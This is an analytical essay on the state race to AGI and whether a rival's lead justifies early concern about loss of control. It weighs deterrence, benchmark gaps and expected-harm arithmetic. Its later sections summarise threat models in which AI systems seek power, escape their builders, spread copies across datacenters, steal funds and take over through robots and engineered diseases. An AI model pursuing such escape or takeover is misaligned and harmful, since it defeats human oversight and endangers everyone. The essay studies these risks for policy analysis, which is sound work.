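# The race between states to artificial general intelligence, and whether a rival's lead is reason to worry early about loss of control

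## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI race between states is a competition in which governments, usually working through private companies, try to build very capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Writers on the subject mostly discuss a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the superintelligence that might follow it. Nobody knows when either will exist. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that forecasts have since moved earlier, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few think it has already arrived.

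A recurring worry in this literature is that if a rival state builds a military AGI first, everyone else is in danger whether or not the rival manages to control it, and that a government that starts worrying only once the system exists has started too late. Some people take this as a reason for early work on safety, defense and diplomacy, and others as a reason to build AGI first. The two conclusions often appear together, but the second needs much more support than the first.

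### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and they have in mind systems that can pursue complex goals on their own over long periods. Two people may therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived only because they define it differently.

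*Superintelligence*, or ASI, is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Much of the strategic literature concerns superintelligence rather than AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) focuses on superintelligence because it makes the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. With AGI, the paper argues, a state might gain more by spreading the technology through its economy than by leading in its development, and several narrow but superhuman systems might bring similar economic benefits. Applying a claim about superintelligence to AGI therefore requires assuming that superintelligence would quickly follow AGI. The usual mechanism is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and each generation helps build a better one.

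*Military-grade AGI* is AGI that a state has connected to its armed forces, cyber operations or weapons research. The term refers to how the AGI is used, not to a higher technical standard. The same model could draft contracts for a law firm and help a defense ministry search another country's air-defense software for flaws. A rival that already had civilian AGI might need only a policy decision and some engineering to make it military-grade.

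*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those who run it, and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. A system that misbehaves until an operator switches it off has caused an accident, not a loss of control. Katzke and Futerman describe how loss of control could come about. Designers might specify the wrong goal, or training might instill a goal other than the one they specified. A sufficiently intelligent system might also seek power, without any malice, because power helps with almost any goal. They also observe that autonomous action is a large part of what would make superintelligence militarily useful, and this same autonomy makes loss of control possible.

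Using AGI deliberately to cause harm is a separate danger from losing control of it. A government that orders its AGI to disable a neighbor's power grid still controls the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accordingly list takeover by misaligned AGI (a system whose goals conflict with human values) apart from catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI (a system that acts as its users or designers intend). The two dangers also need different remedies. Research that makes AI systems more obedient reduces the risk of losing control of them, but it also makes them more dependable weapons for a hostile government. Threats of retaliation can restrain that government, but may not affect a system that has stopped taking its orders.

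One case on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list is hard to place among these. Every AI system might do what its user wants while competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to AI, until institutions no longer respond to human wishes. This falls outside the definition of loss of control above, though the outcome could be similar.

*Early worry* is spending on research, monitoring, defense or diplomacy about loss of control before AGI exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as *racing* when the main purpose of its actions on advanced AI is to speed up its own development and reach AGI before others. A racing state has reason to refuse rules that would slow it down, and to slow its competitors if it can. Early worry can therefore conflict with racing. A typical product of early worry is a rule that companies must pass safety tests before training a larger model, and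 those tests take time.

### The argument in four premises

1. A rival state may reach military-grade AGI first.
2. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival can dominate other states.
3. If the rival loses control of it, the system endangers other states as well.
4. Preparing takes longer than the warning anyone is likely to get.

Therefore other states should worry before a rival's AGI arrives.

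The argument centers on a dilemma. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* states it plainly in a summary of a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. A state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, or the security of all states if it loses control.

What makes this attractive is how little one has to know about the rival's engineers. Let *p* be the chance that the rival arrives first and *q* the chance that it then loses control. Let *D* be the harm to outsiders if it keeps control and *L* the harm to them if it does not. The expected harm is

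*p* × [(1 − *q*) × *D* + *q* × *L*].

If *D* and *L* are about equal, *q* drops out and the total is *p* × *D*. Someone who thinks the rival's engineers are excellent should then be as alarmed as someone who thinks they are reckless.

However, they should spend their money differently. Early worry is about loss of control, which accounts only for the part *p* × *q* × *L*. A reader who thinks *q* is tiny still has grounds to fear the rival and to build defenses against domination, but hardly any grounds to pay for research on controlling AI. So a conclusion about loss of control in particular requires *q* to be more than negligible. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. That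 finding is weak evidence for a high *q* and a poor basis for setting *q* at zero.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the dangers could arise at different stages, including long after the first AGI. The dilemma therefore doesn't present a single moment of choice. A rival might dominate its neighbors for some years and then lose control of its AI, in which case the neighbors would suffer both harms.

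The fourth premise compares warning time with preparation time. *Warning time* is the interval between an unmistakable sign that AGI is near and its arrival. *Preparation time* is how long it takes to get safety methods, defenses or a verified agreement ready. If, for illustration, preparation takes six years and the sign comes two years before AGI, a government that waits for the sign will be ready four years after AGI arrives. If preparation takes two years and the sign comes six years before, the government can wait for it and still be ready in time.

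Being late would matter less if a state could catch up afterwards, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone could if a superintelligence were determined to resist. They write that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence. This leaves open how much time would remain once a system merely matched skilled people.

### What "we must get there first" adds

Nothing so far tells a state to build anything. The inference from "a rival's AGI would endanger us" to "therefore we must get there first" needs at least three more premises:

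5. Racing raises one's own chance of arriving first.
6. One would keep control of the AGI oneself.
7. The rival will race regardless of what one does.

If racing does not improve the odds, perhaps because the rival steals each advance, it achieves little. If the racing state would itself lose control, the third premise applies to it too, and winning causes the disaster that racing was meant to prevent. If the rival would have responded to restraint by holding back, racing gives up an outcome in which nobody faced the danger.

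A numerical example from Katzke and Futerman shows how easy it is to assume these premises without noticing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it does not build, there is a 20% chance that China will. It considers a Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as bad as losing control of its own. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for not building, so a government that cares above all about its own survival builds.

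All three extra premises are in those figures. The comparison assumes that building first removes the Chinese danger entirely. If it only halves China's chance of getting there, the risk from building becomes 10% plus nine-tenths of 10%, or 19%, and the advantage has all but gone. The comparison also depends on the 10% estimate of America's own failure; at 25%, holding back is safer. Finally, the 20% stays fixed whatever Washington does. If American restraint, backed by an agreement that inspectors could check, brought China's chance down to 5%, holding back would again be safer. (Whether restraint can work like this depends on which game the two states are playing.)

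Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the case for racing down somewhat differently, into four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. The condition of control in the second assumption is easy to overlook. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and argue that a state's own behavior affects what its opponent does.

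The case for preparing early does not depend on any of the three additional premises. Preparing early makes sense even for a state that has no hope of winning the race or is not competing. Brazil or Japan, for example, could accept all four original premises without having an AGI project. A state that is racing has the same reason to prepare, and a further one because it could lose control of its own system.

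### Where the pieces come from

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the idea of a race between states to build artificial general intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It also calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition included in the longer excerpt on Bookmate. Good thus raised both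 urgency and control, but he wanted the machine built early for humanity's sake and did not mention a rival state.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the strategic vocabulary. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard definition of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A year earlier, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each with an incentive to skimp on safety precautions to finish first. They found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, and were surprised to find that teams' information about one another can increase it too. Later writers put states in the position of these teams.

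Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning the race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner complete dominance over everyone without it, and he thought China could compete once its leaders took AGI seriously. He also worried about losing control of AI. He thought a tight race would leave no margin for safety, whereas an American-led coalition with a lead of around two years could slow down at critical moments. He considered a safety treaty between the two governments fanciful because each would be too tempted to break out of it.

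The replies that followed mostly grant him his premises. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would overpower any military. They argue that rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it finished, and that losing control would mean losing control of something stronger than any army. An advantage that large would probably also require very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even success would give a handful of people the means to dominate their own country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin by granting the racers' assumptions, but later dispute the assumptions that AGI would confer a decisive advantage and that others are racing. More recently, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) presents a formal model in which a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, depending mainly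 on how bad losing control would be.

### The same argument from Beijing

None of the premises is specific to one country, so an official in Beijing can treat the United States as the rival, and some of the premises then become easier to believe. It is close to the conventional view that the United States may reach AGI first, since Aschenbrenner himself wrote that it had the lead. American advocates have also come close to announcing that it would use a controlled AGI to dominate others. Katzke and Futerman point to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", and they conclude that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. They add that Chinese strategists consider mutual vulnerability between powers important, and that superintelligence could end it. An American loss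 of control would endanger China in the same way that a Chinese one would endanger the United States.

Aschenbrenner proposed that once it was clear the United States would decisively win, it should offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms. The offer would also look different to a Chinese official, because on Aschenbrenner's own account of superintelligence, nobody could then make the United States keep its promise.

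So the case for early worry applies to China with little change. The case for racing needs the same three additions there, and the one about arriving first is harder to meet for a state that starts behind. This is Western authors' reconstruction of the Chinese position, and it does not establish that Chinese leaders reason this way. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. The premise that the rival races regardless would then be true partly because people in Washington had assumed it.

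## Whether arriving first gives lasting military dominance

The second premise is that a rival that controls military-grade AGI could dominate other states. Most writers who accept this have in mind Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Such a lead is far greater than having the best army, and a state could win most of its wars without coming close to it.

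Katzke and Futerman use a narrower idea, a decisive *military* advantage over states without superintelligence, and set two conditions for it. First, military capability would have to increase suddenly. If it increased gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or could see where the project was heading and interfere while it was still weak. Second, the new capability would have to defeat nuclear retaliation. They point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to lose a major city in the process. A superior weapon would therefore change little if China could still destroy a major American city.

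These conditions depend on each other. A nuclear-armed state that sees a threat to its arsenal will hide, move or multiply its weapons, which takes time. It will have that time if the leading state's capability improves slowly, but may not if it improves suddenly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the leading state could build the means to disarm its rival before the rival adapted.

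### From faster research to a disarming strike

*Situational Awareness* argues in detail that both conditions would hold. Aschenbrenner expects that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they will quickly produce superintelligence. Billions of AI systems would then work on military technology, compressing a century of progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, his example of what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. An American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more.

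For a lead in AI to become lasting military dominance, AI has to handle the whole of AI research, including the choice of what to try next, and each gain has to speed up the next by enough to outweigh any growing difficulty. The leading state then has to turn the new designs into weapons. Expert opinion gives the early steps some support. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But these were experts on AI, not on arms production. Aschenbrenner thinks robots would automate the factories too, but that requires robotics to advance as fast as software, and so far it has lagged.

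The Gulf War comparison also leaves out the harder case of a nuclear-armed adversary, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues separately that superintelligence could destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary could use them.

The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest reply in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority in warheads, and in everything else, has given Washington no noticeable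 ability to stop the North Korean weapons program. A state with AGI would face the same limit unless it could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike or defend itself almost perfectly against them.

Hacking looks like the quickest way to disarm a rival, since it needs no new factories. The attacker's AGI would have to get into the weapons or the systems that carry launch orders, stay hidden, and shut everything down simultaneously. Much of this equipment has no connection to outside networks, and Fearon expects states to isolate it more strictly as the threat grows. Some orders have to travel by radio, and he suggests protecting them with both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. Even if an attack on communications succeeded, its effects would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or overthrow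 the government before the victim recovered. Damage to the weapons themselves could last longer. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems by then.

Aschenbrenner's first example is finding submarines and mobile missile launchers with better sensors and analysis. He also suggests that millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. The attacker would have to track every hidden weapon at once and hit them all almost simultaneously, because one surviving submarine can destroy several cities. If a state had 20 hidden submarines and launchers, and the attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 20 would be only 36%.

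No one could know that the figure was 95%, either. Fearon points out that a first strike happens once, depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and can't be rehearsed realistically. He draws on a book by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data may be computationally intractable no matter how good the computer is, and that decoys can make the problem arbitrarily harder. The defender could also use cruder methods, such as keeping bombers in the air, burying spare weapons, or putting missile submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy navy.

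A state that could not destroy the weapons might try to stop them in flight. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies intercepted, and he imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A 99% interception rate is excellent against conventional warheads, but it would let through an average of three out of 300 nuclear warheads, with only a 5% chance of stopping them all. A second, equally good and independent layer of defense would raise that chance to about 97%, so the number of interceptors could matter a great deal. But the layers are not independent if the same decoy or maneuver can defeat both.

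Fearon thinks that tracking many hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably would almost surely become computationally impossible. Instead of using missiles, an opponent could also smuggle in small devices along existing drug routes or release underwater drones near a port. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses cannot stop, and Fearon thinks it decided to do so partly out of worry about those defenses.

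The remaining possibility is weapons nobody has thought of yet. Aschenbrenner suggests that a superintelligence might find a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely, and he expects entirely new scientific paradigms. Nobody can list what would have to work for this route to succeed, so it is hard to refute or rely on. Fearon complains that we cannot discuss policy if we may assume AGI can do anything physics allows. He adds that racing would then make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Rendall and colleagues take our ignorance more seriously, suggesting that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

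### How sure an attacker would have to be

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, gives a formula for the point at which a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile. Let *π* be the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* a fixed cost of striking. A government indifferent to everything else would strike only if the prize were worth more than

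[*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*] / *π*.

If we ignore *I* and *π* is 36%, as in the submarine example, the prize must be worth about 1.8 times the damage from nuclear retaliation. If *π* is 99%, the prize need be worth only a hundredth of that damage. So to make a first strike tempting, AGI would have to bring the odds of success close to certainty, but not all the way. A leader would still have to risk several cities on an estimate that no test could confirm.

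The paper itself assumes instead that whoever reaches AGI first, and controls it, dominates the loser in every domain, so that the loser has no credible second strike. It concludes that a state which waits does nothing to reduce the danger of catastrophe, whereas in a nuclear standoff waiting preserves the peace. Fearon's chapter disputes the assumption of dominance, and if he is right, the contrast with a nuclear standoff largely disappears.

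*Situational Awareness* was published more than a year before Fearon's chapter, but it contains material for a reply. Nearly every countermeasure Fearon lists takes time. A state with a lead of several years and automated factories might build sensors and interceptors faster than its opponent could build decoys and submarines, and it could keep changing the threat. Fearon grants, in discussing conventional missiles, that delays could matter and that a defender would benefit from time to adjust.

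This reply is strongest if the lead is years long. With a lead of months, the attacker would have to rely mostly on hacking and other methods that need little new hardware, and the victim may recover quickly from some of those. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing than the reply when a state has varied, well-hidden nuclear forces and some warning, but it is weaker for a small arsenal in known locations or one that an enemy has already penetrated undetected.

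### Whether the lead would last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels and doubt that moving up any single level would be decisive. A state at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The leader would then need to get far ahead, but several factors help a follower keep up. If more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation.

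A rival can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level means withstanding priority operations by well-resourced states. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of work is unlikely to get them to level four. Aschenbrenner, who also sees theft as a danger, thinks that China could steal a finished automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion, so the long American lead he hopes for depends on the laboratories improving their security first. A thief would still need the chips to run the stolen model and the skill to improve it. If the leader's models were improving quickly, a stolen model would soon be out of date.

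Aschenbrenner's main answer on timing is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months. He thinks the first superintelligences might be decisive even before they are widely deployed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would make loss of control more likely, and that a state has a decisive advantage only while it controls the system. This shouldn't reassure outsiders, but it makes the outcome in the second premise less likely.

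Another objection is that advanced AI may not quickly give a state military dominance. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe use the history of electricity to understand AI, since both are general-purpose technologies, which find uses across most of an economy. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize the argument, the history of such technologies makes it rather unlikely that a state could turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured. Katzke and Futerman, who cite the same work, conclude that if AI spread gradually in this way, other states could probably stay roughly level by developing and spreading their own.

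Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it, and that the people making those decisions have different goals and information. He thinks the most important military benefits of AGI may go to whichever state uses it to make its defense industry radically more efficient, which need not be the state that builds AGI first.

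An obvious weakness of the analogy with electricity is that AGI, unlike electric motors, might design better versions of itself and plan its own installation. It is less clear whether it could also speed up military procurement. The history is a reason to expect a delay between invention and military power, but we cannot infer from it how much of that delay would remain once AI did most of the work.

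### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

No public test compares the military AI of the United States and China. The nearest substitutes compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, whose weights their developers don't release. The leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so the gap between the two types roughly indicates the gap between the countries.

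In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability. Its earlier estimate was three months. The four-month gap equaled 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Comparisons between individual models are less precise. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, and the uncertainty ranges around those scores mostly overlap.

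A July 2026 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag in hacking alone at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. It did worse on longer simulated attacks. In one, a 32-step attack through a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders.

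AISI warns against drawing conclusions from this about other capabilities. It also says the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. They apparently had not by July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. AISI tested K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they judged it significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent frontier models, although it outperformed GLM-5.2, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index.

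All of this may understate the lag somewhat. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks. It suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect.

Suppose the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every four months. If the follower lags by *m* months, the leader's best model can then do tasks 2^(*m*/4) times as long as the follower's can. That is twice as long for a four-month lag and about 3.4 times as long for a seven-month lag. When the follower's best model can do ten-hour tasks, the leader's can do tasks of 20 to 34 hours. If the lag Epoch puts at four months were really eight, the leader's model could do tasks four times as long.

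These factors do not show whether the lead is decisive. Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can help disarm a nuclear power, or whether task length is the right measure. The threshold might lie between the capabilities of the two countries' models or far above both.

If AI made military research ten times faster, a lead of four to seven months would be worth about three to six years of ordinary progress, well short of the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison. But if the doubling time fell to one month during an intelligence explosion, a seven-month lead would amount to a factor of 128. The measured gap is therefore some evidence against a decisive lead today, but only weak evidence about a period of much faster progress.

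The tests also cover only the models that companies have made available. A laboratory may have a better one in house, and a model's score does not show how many copies a country has the chips to run or how widely its armed forces use them. For an official in Beijing, the rival has the lead, and uncertainty about what the figures omit is a reason for alarm.

### If the advantage is large but not decisive

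If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, states with well-protected nuclear forces would have little reason to fear conquest. But the argument depends on the ability to retaliate, so it doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons unless an ally would retaliate on their behalf. A rival with AGI could still dominate countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor such an ally, so the premise that arriving first gives lasting military dominance would hold in a weaker form.

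Nuclear-armed states could also lose things they care about. Fearon observes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks AGI could similarly help a state seize marginal territory. His most serious example is Taiwan, where better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. An attacker would be greatly strengthened, at least for a while, if it could shut down an enemy's command systems while keeping intruders out of its own. But he guesses that AGI would favor the defense overall once more than one state had it, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and heavier fire.

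Nuclear weapons don't rule out war in such cases. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. The side losing on the battlefield can still outbid the other, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is. A government that overestimated its AGI might start such a conflict by mistake. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues think that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

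This weakens the case for racing more than the case for preparing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without a decisive advantage, an AGI race has no clear finishing line. Losing would also be much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate the other nations, at least if they acted together, and they might catch up later. A government would still want better air defenses and more secure communications, but it could build these without trying to reach AGI first.

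A smaller advantage also makes the expected harm to outsiders depend on the chance that the rival loses control. Suppose the harm is 100 if the rival loses control and 30 if it keeps it. Once the rival has AGI, the expected harm is 37 if the chance of losing control is 10%, and 65 if it is 50%. Outsiders then have good reason to care how competent the rival's engineers are. They also need to know whether losing control would really do that much harm. Fearon's chapter does not answer this, since he says he has no considered view on AI systems that are themselves a threat to security.

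## Why a rival's AGI is dangerous even if the rival loses control of it

The third premise is that an AGI its builder cannot control would endanger other countries as well as the builder's own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines this premise with the claim about domination, and concludes that other states would threaten to sabotage a rival's AGI project whether they feared that the rival would dominate them or that it would lose control of the AGI.

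A builder that loses control of its AGI is among the victims, rather than gaining at its rivals' expense. Katzke and Futerman direct this point at governments that want to race, which assume that their system could overwhelm another superpower. Such a system could presumably also overwhelm its own builder, whose army is not much stronger. They add that a system with a decisive advantage would have to beat every other advanced AI of its day and any plausible coalition of AI systems and armies, so the builder would have nobody left to call on for help. A government could reject this argument by doubting that AGI would be so powerful, but it would then lose its main reason to race.

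The argument has a gap, because what a system can do depends partly on what it is connected to and who obeys it, and both may change when its builder loses control.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways a state might lose control of AI. Its armed forces and companies could come to depend on AI so heavily that people no longer had any real say. A single person could release a capable system without safeguards. Or AI systems could do AI research so quickly that safeguards fell behind. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think losing control would be highly likely if anyone started such a process at full speed with the best safeguards available when they wrote, partly because nobody can test its later stages repeatedly without risking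 disaster.

### What doubt about control does to the value of winning

How much should a government care who builds AGI first? The figures below are illustrative and don't estimate anything. Let *q* be the chance that the builder keeps control (in the earlier formula, *q* was the chance of losing it), and suppose it is the same for both states. Count the harm to the government's country as 1 if either builder loses control, 0.5 if the rival keeps control and dominates, and 0 if the government itself keeps control. The expected harm is then

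0.5*q* + (1 − *q*) if the rival is first, and

1 − *q* if the government is first.

| Chance that the builder keeps control | Harm if the rival is first | Harm if one's own state is first | Benefit of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Doubt about control makes the rival's AGI more threatening, but it also makes beating the rival less useful. The benefit of winning is 0.5*q*, because winning helps only if the builder keeps control. A government that puts *q* at 20% therefore has very little reason to race, even though it has plenty of reason to worry about its rival's AGI. At 90%, domination accounts for most of the threat from the rival (0.45 of the 0.55), and research on controlling AI would address only the remaining 0.10.

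The two states may not be equally careful. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of keeping control of its AGI and the government only 40%, perhaps because the government has skipped safety work. If loss of control counts as a harm of 1, an AGI the rival controls as 0.5, and one the government controls as 0, then the expected harm is 0.55 if the rival wins and 0.60 if the government does. The government should therefore prefer to lose. With these values, winning is better for the government only if its chance of keeping control is more than half the rival's.

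The 0.5 is a value judgment about how bad domination is compared with an uncontrolled AGI, and people have judged this very differently. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton taking the opposite view, that slavery under the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending humanity. He thought the first atomic test might carry such a chance by setting fire to the atmosphere. If *q* is 90%, winning reduces the expected harm by 0.90 when domination counts as 1, but by only 0.09 when it counts as 0.1.

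Hendrycks and colleagues report that Compton also told Robert Oppenheimer that any risk above three in a million was too high, and that the test went ahead because calculations suggested the real risk was lower. They would like states to stay near that threshold with AI. A builder with a 90% chance of keeping control has a 10% chance of losing it, which is more than 30,000 times the threshold.

The example favors racing by assuming that a government's own AGI does its country no harm while the government controls it. It also assumes that one of the two states will build AGI; if neither did, the harm would be zero. The most important assumption here is that losing control of AGI always does the maximum harm, whichever state loses it.

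### How far the harm would spread

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classifies failures by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. According to the summary in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a "deviation" is neither severe nor persistent, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. The *Playbook* defines strict loss of control as permanent and as affecting all nations, so the third premise is true by definition of a strict loss of control but could easily be false of a bounded one.

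A rival's loss of control over its AGI would not endanger other countries if the AGI could not reach anything outside the rival's defense laboratory. The system could ruin years of weapons research and lock the staff out of their computers, but other countries would hardly notice, and some would be relieved.

A failure confined to a country's own systems can still hurt people elsewhere if those systems include weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and they think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An AGI in charge of such decisions could start a war by misreading an early-warning signal, even if it never escaped the country's systems.

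A rival's AI agents might also escape and damage computers abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars through hacking. An escaped AI might likewise steal money to finance larger projects, while spreading copies of itself across datacenters. Other countries would suffer, so the premise holds, but the harm might be no worse than that from a hostile government with good hackers. Ordinary security measures could also prevent much of it, since secure software helps protect a hospital against an escaped AI just as it does against a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang.

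The victims might also blame the wrong party. If an attack cut power across much of the United States and investigators traced it to a Chinese military AI, Washington would have to decide whether Beijing had ordered it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that when AI-assisted attacks are hard to attribute, the risk of escalation between great powers rises. Threatening to retaliate would not deter the AI, and retaliating would punish a government that might itself be trying to stop the attack. This is one reason rivals might want a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

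The last possibility is that the system takes over generally. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch one version in which an AI gains a physical foothold through robots, releases engineered diseases, and rebuilds the infrastructure it needs once nobody can resist. They offer this as a simplified baseline and expect there are quicker routes. The system need not be hostile, because the main concern, as Rendall and colleagues explain, is that it might harm people as a by-product, for instance by using resources they need. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose anthill a hydroelectric project is about to flood. Neither neutrality nor distance from the country that built the AGI would protect anyone.

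To add these possibilities to the earlier example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that when a builder loses control there is a 70% chance that the loss does no harm to other countries, a 25% chance that agents do harm of 0.2 abroad, and a 5% chance of a takeover, with a harm of 1. The average harm to outsiders is then 0.10 instead of 1, and half of it comes from the takeover, despite its low probability.

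With that change, the expected harm when the rival is first is 0.46 if the rival has a 90% chance of keeping control, but only 0.18 if it has a 20% chance. Outsiders would now be safer if the rival were worse at keeping control. If the chance of damage abroad stayed at 25%, the chance of a takeover would have to be 45% for a loss of control to be as bad for outsiders as domination. A small chance of takeover is therefore enough to make a rival's loss of control dangerous to others, but the claim that it makes no difference whether the rival keeps control requires a large one.

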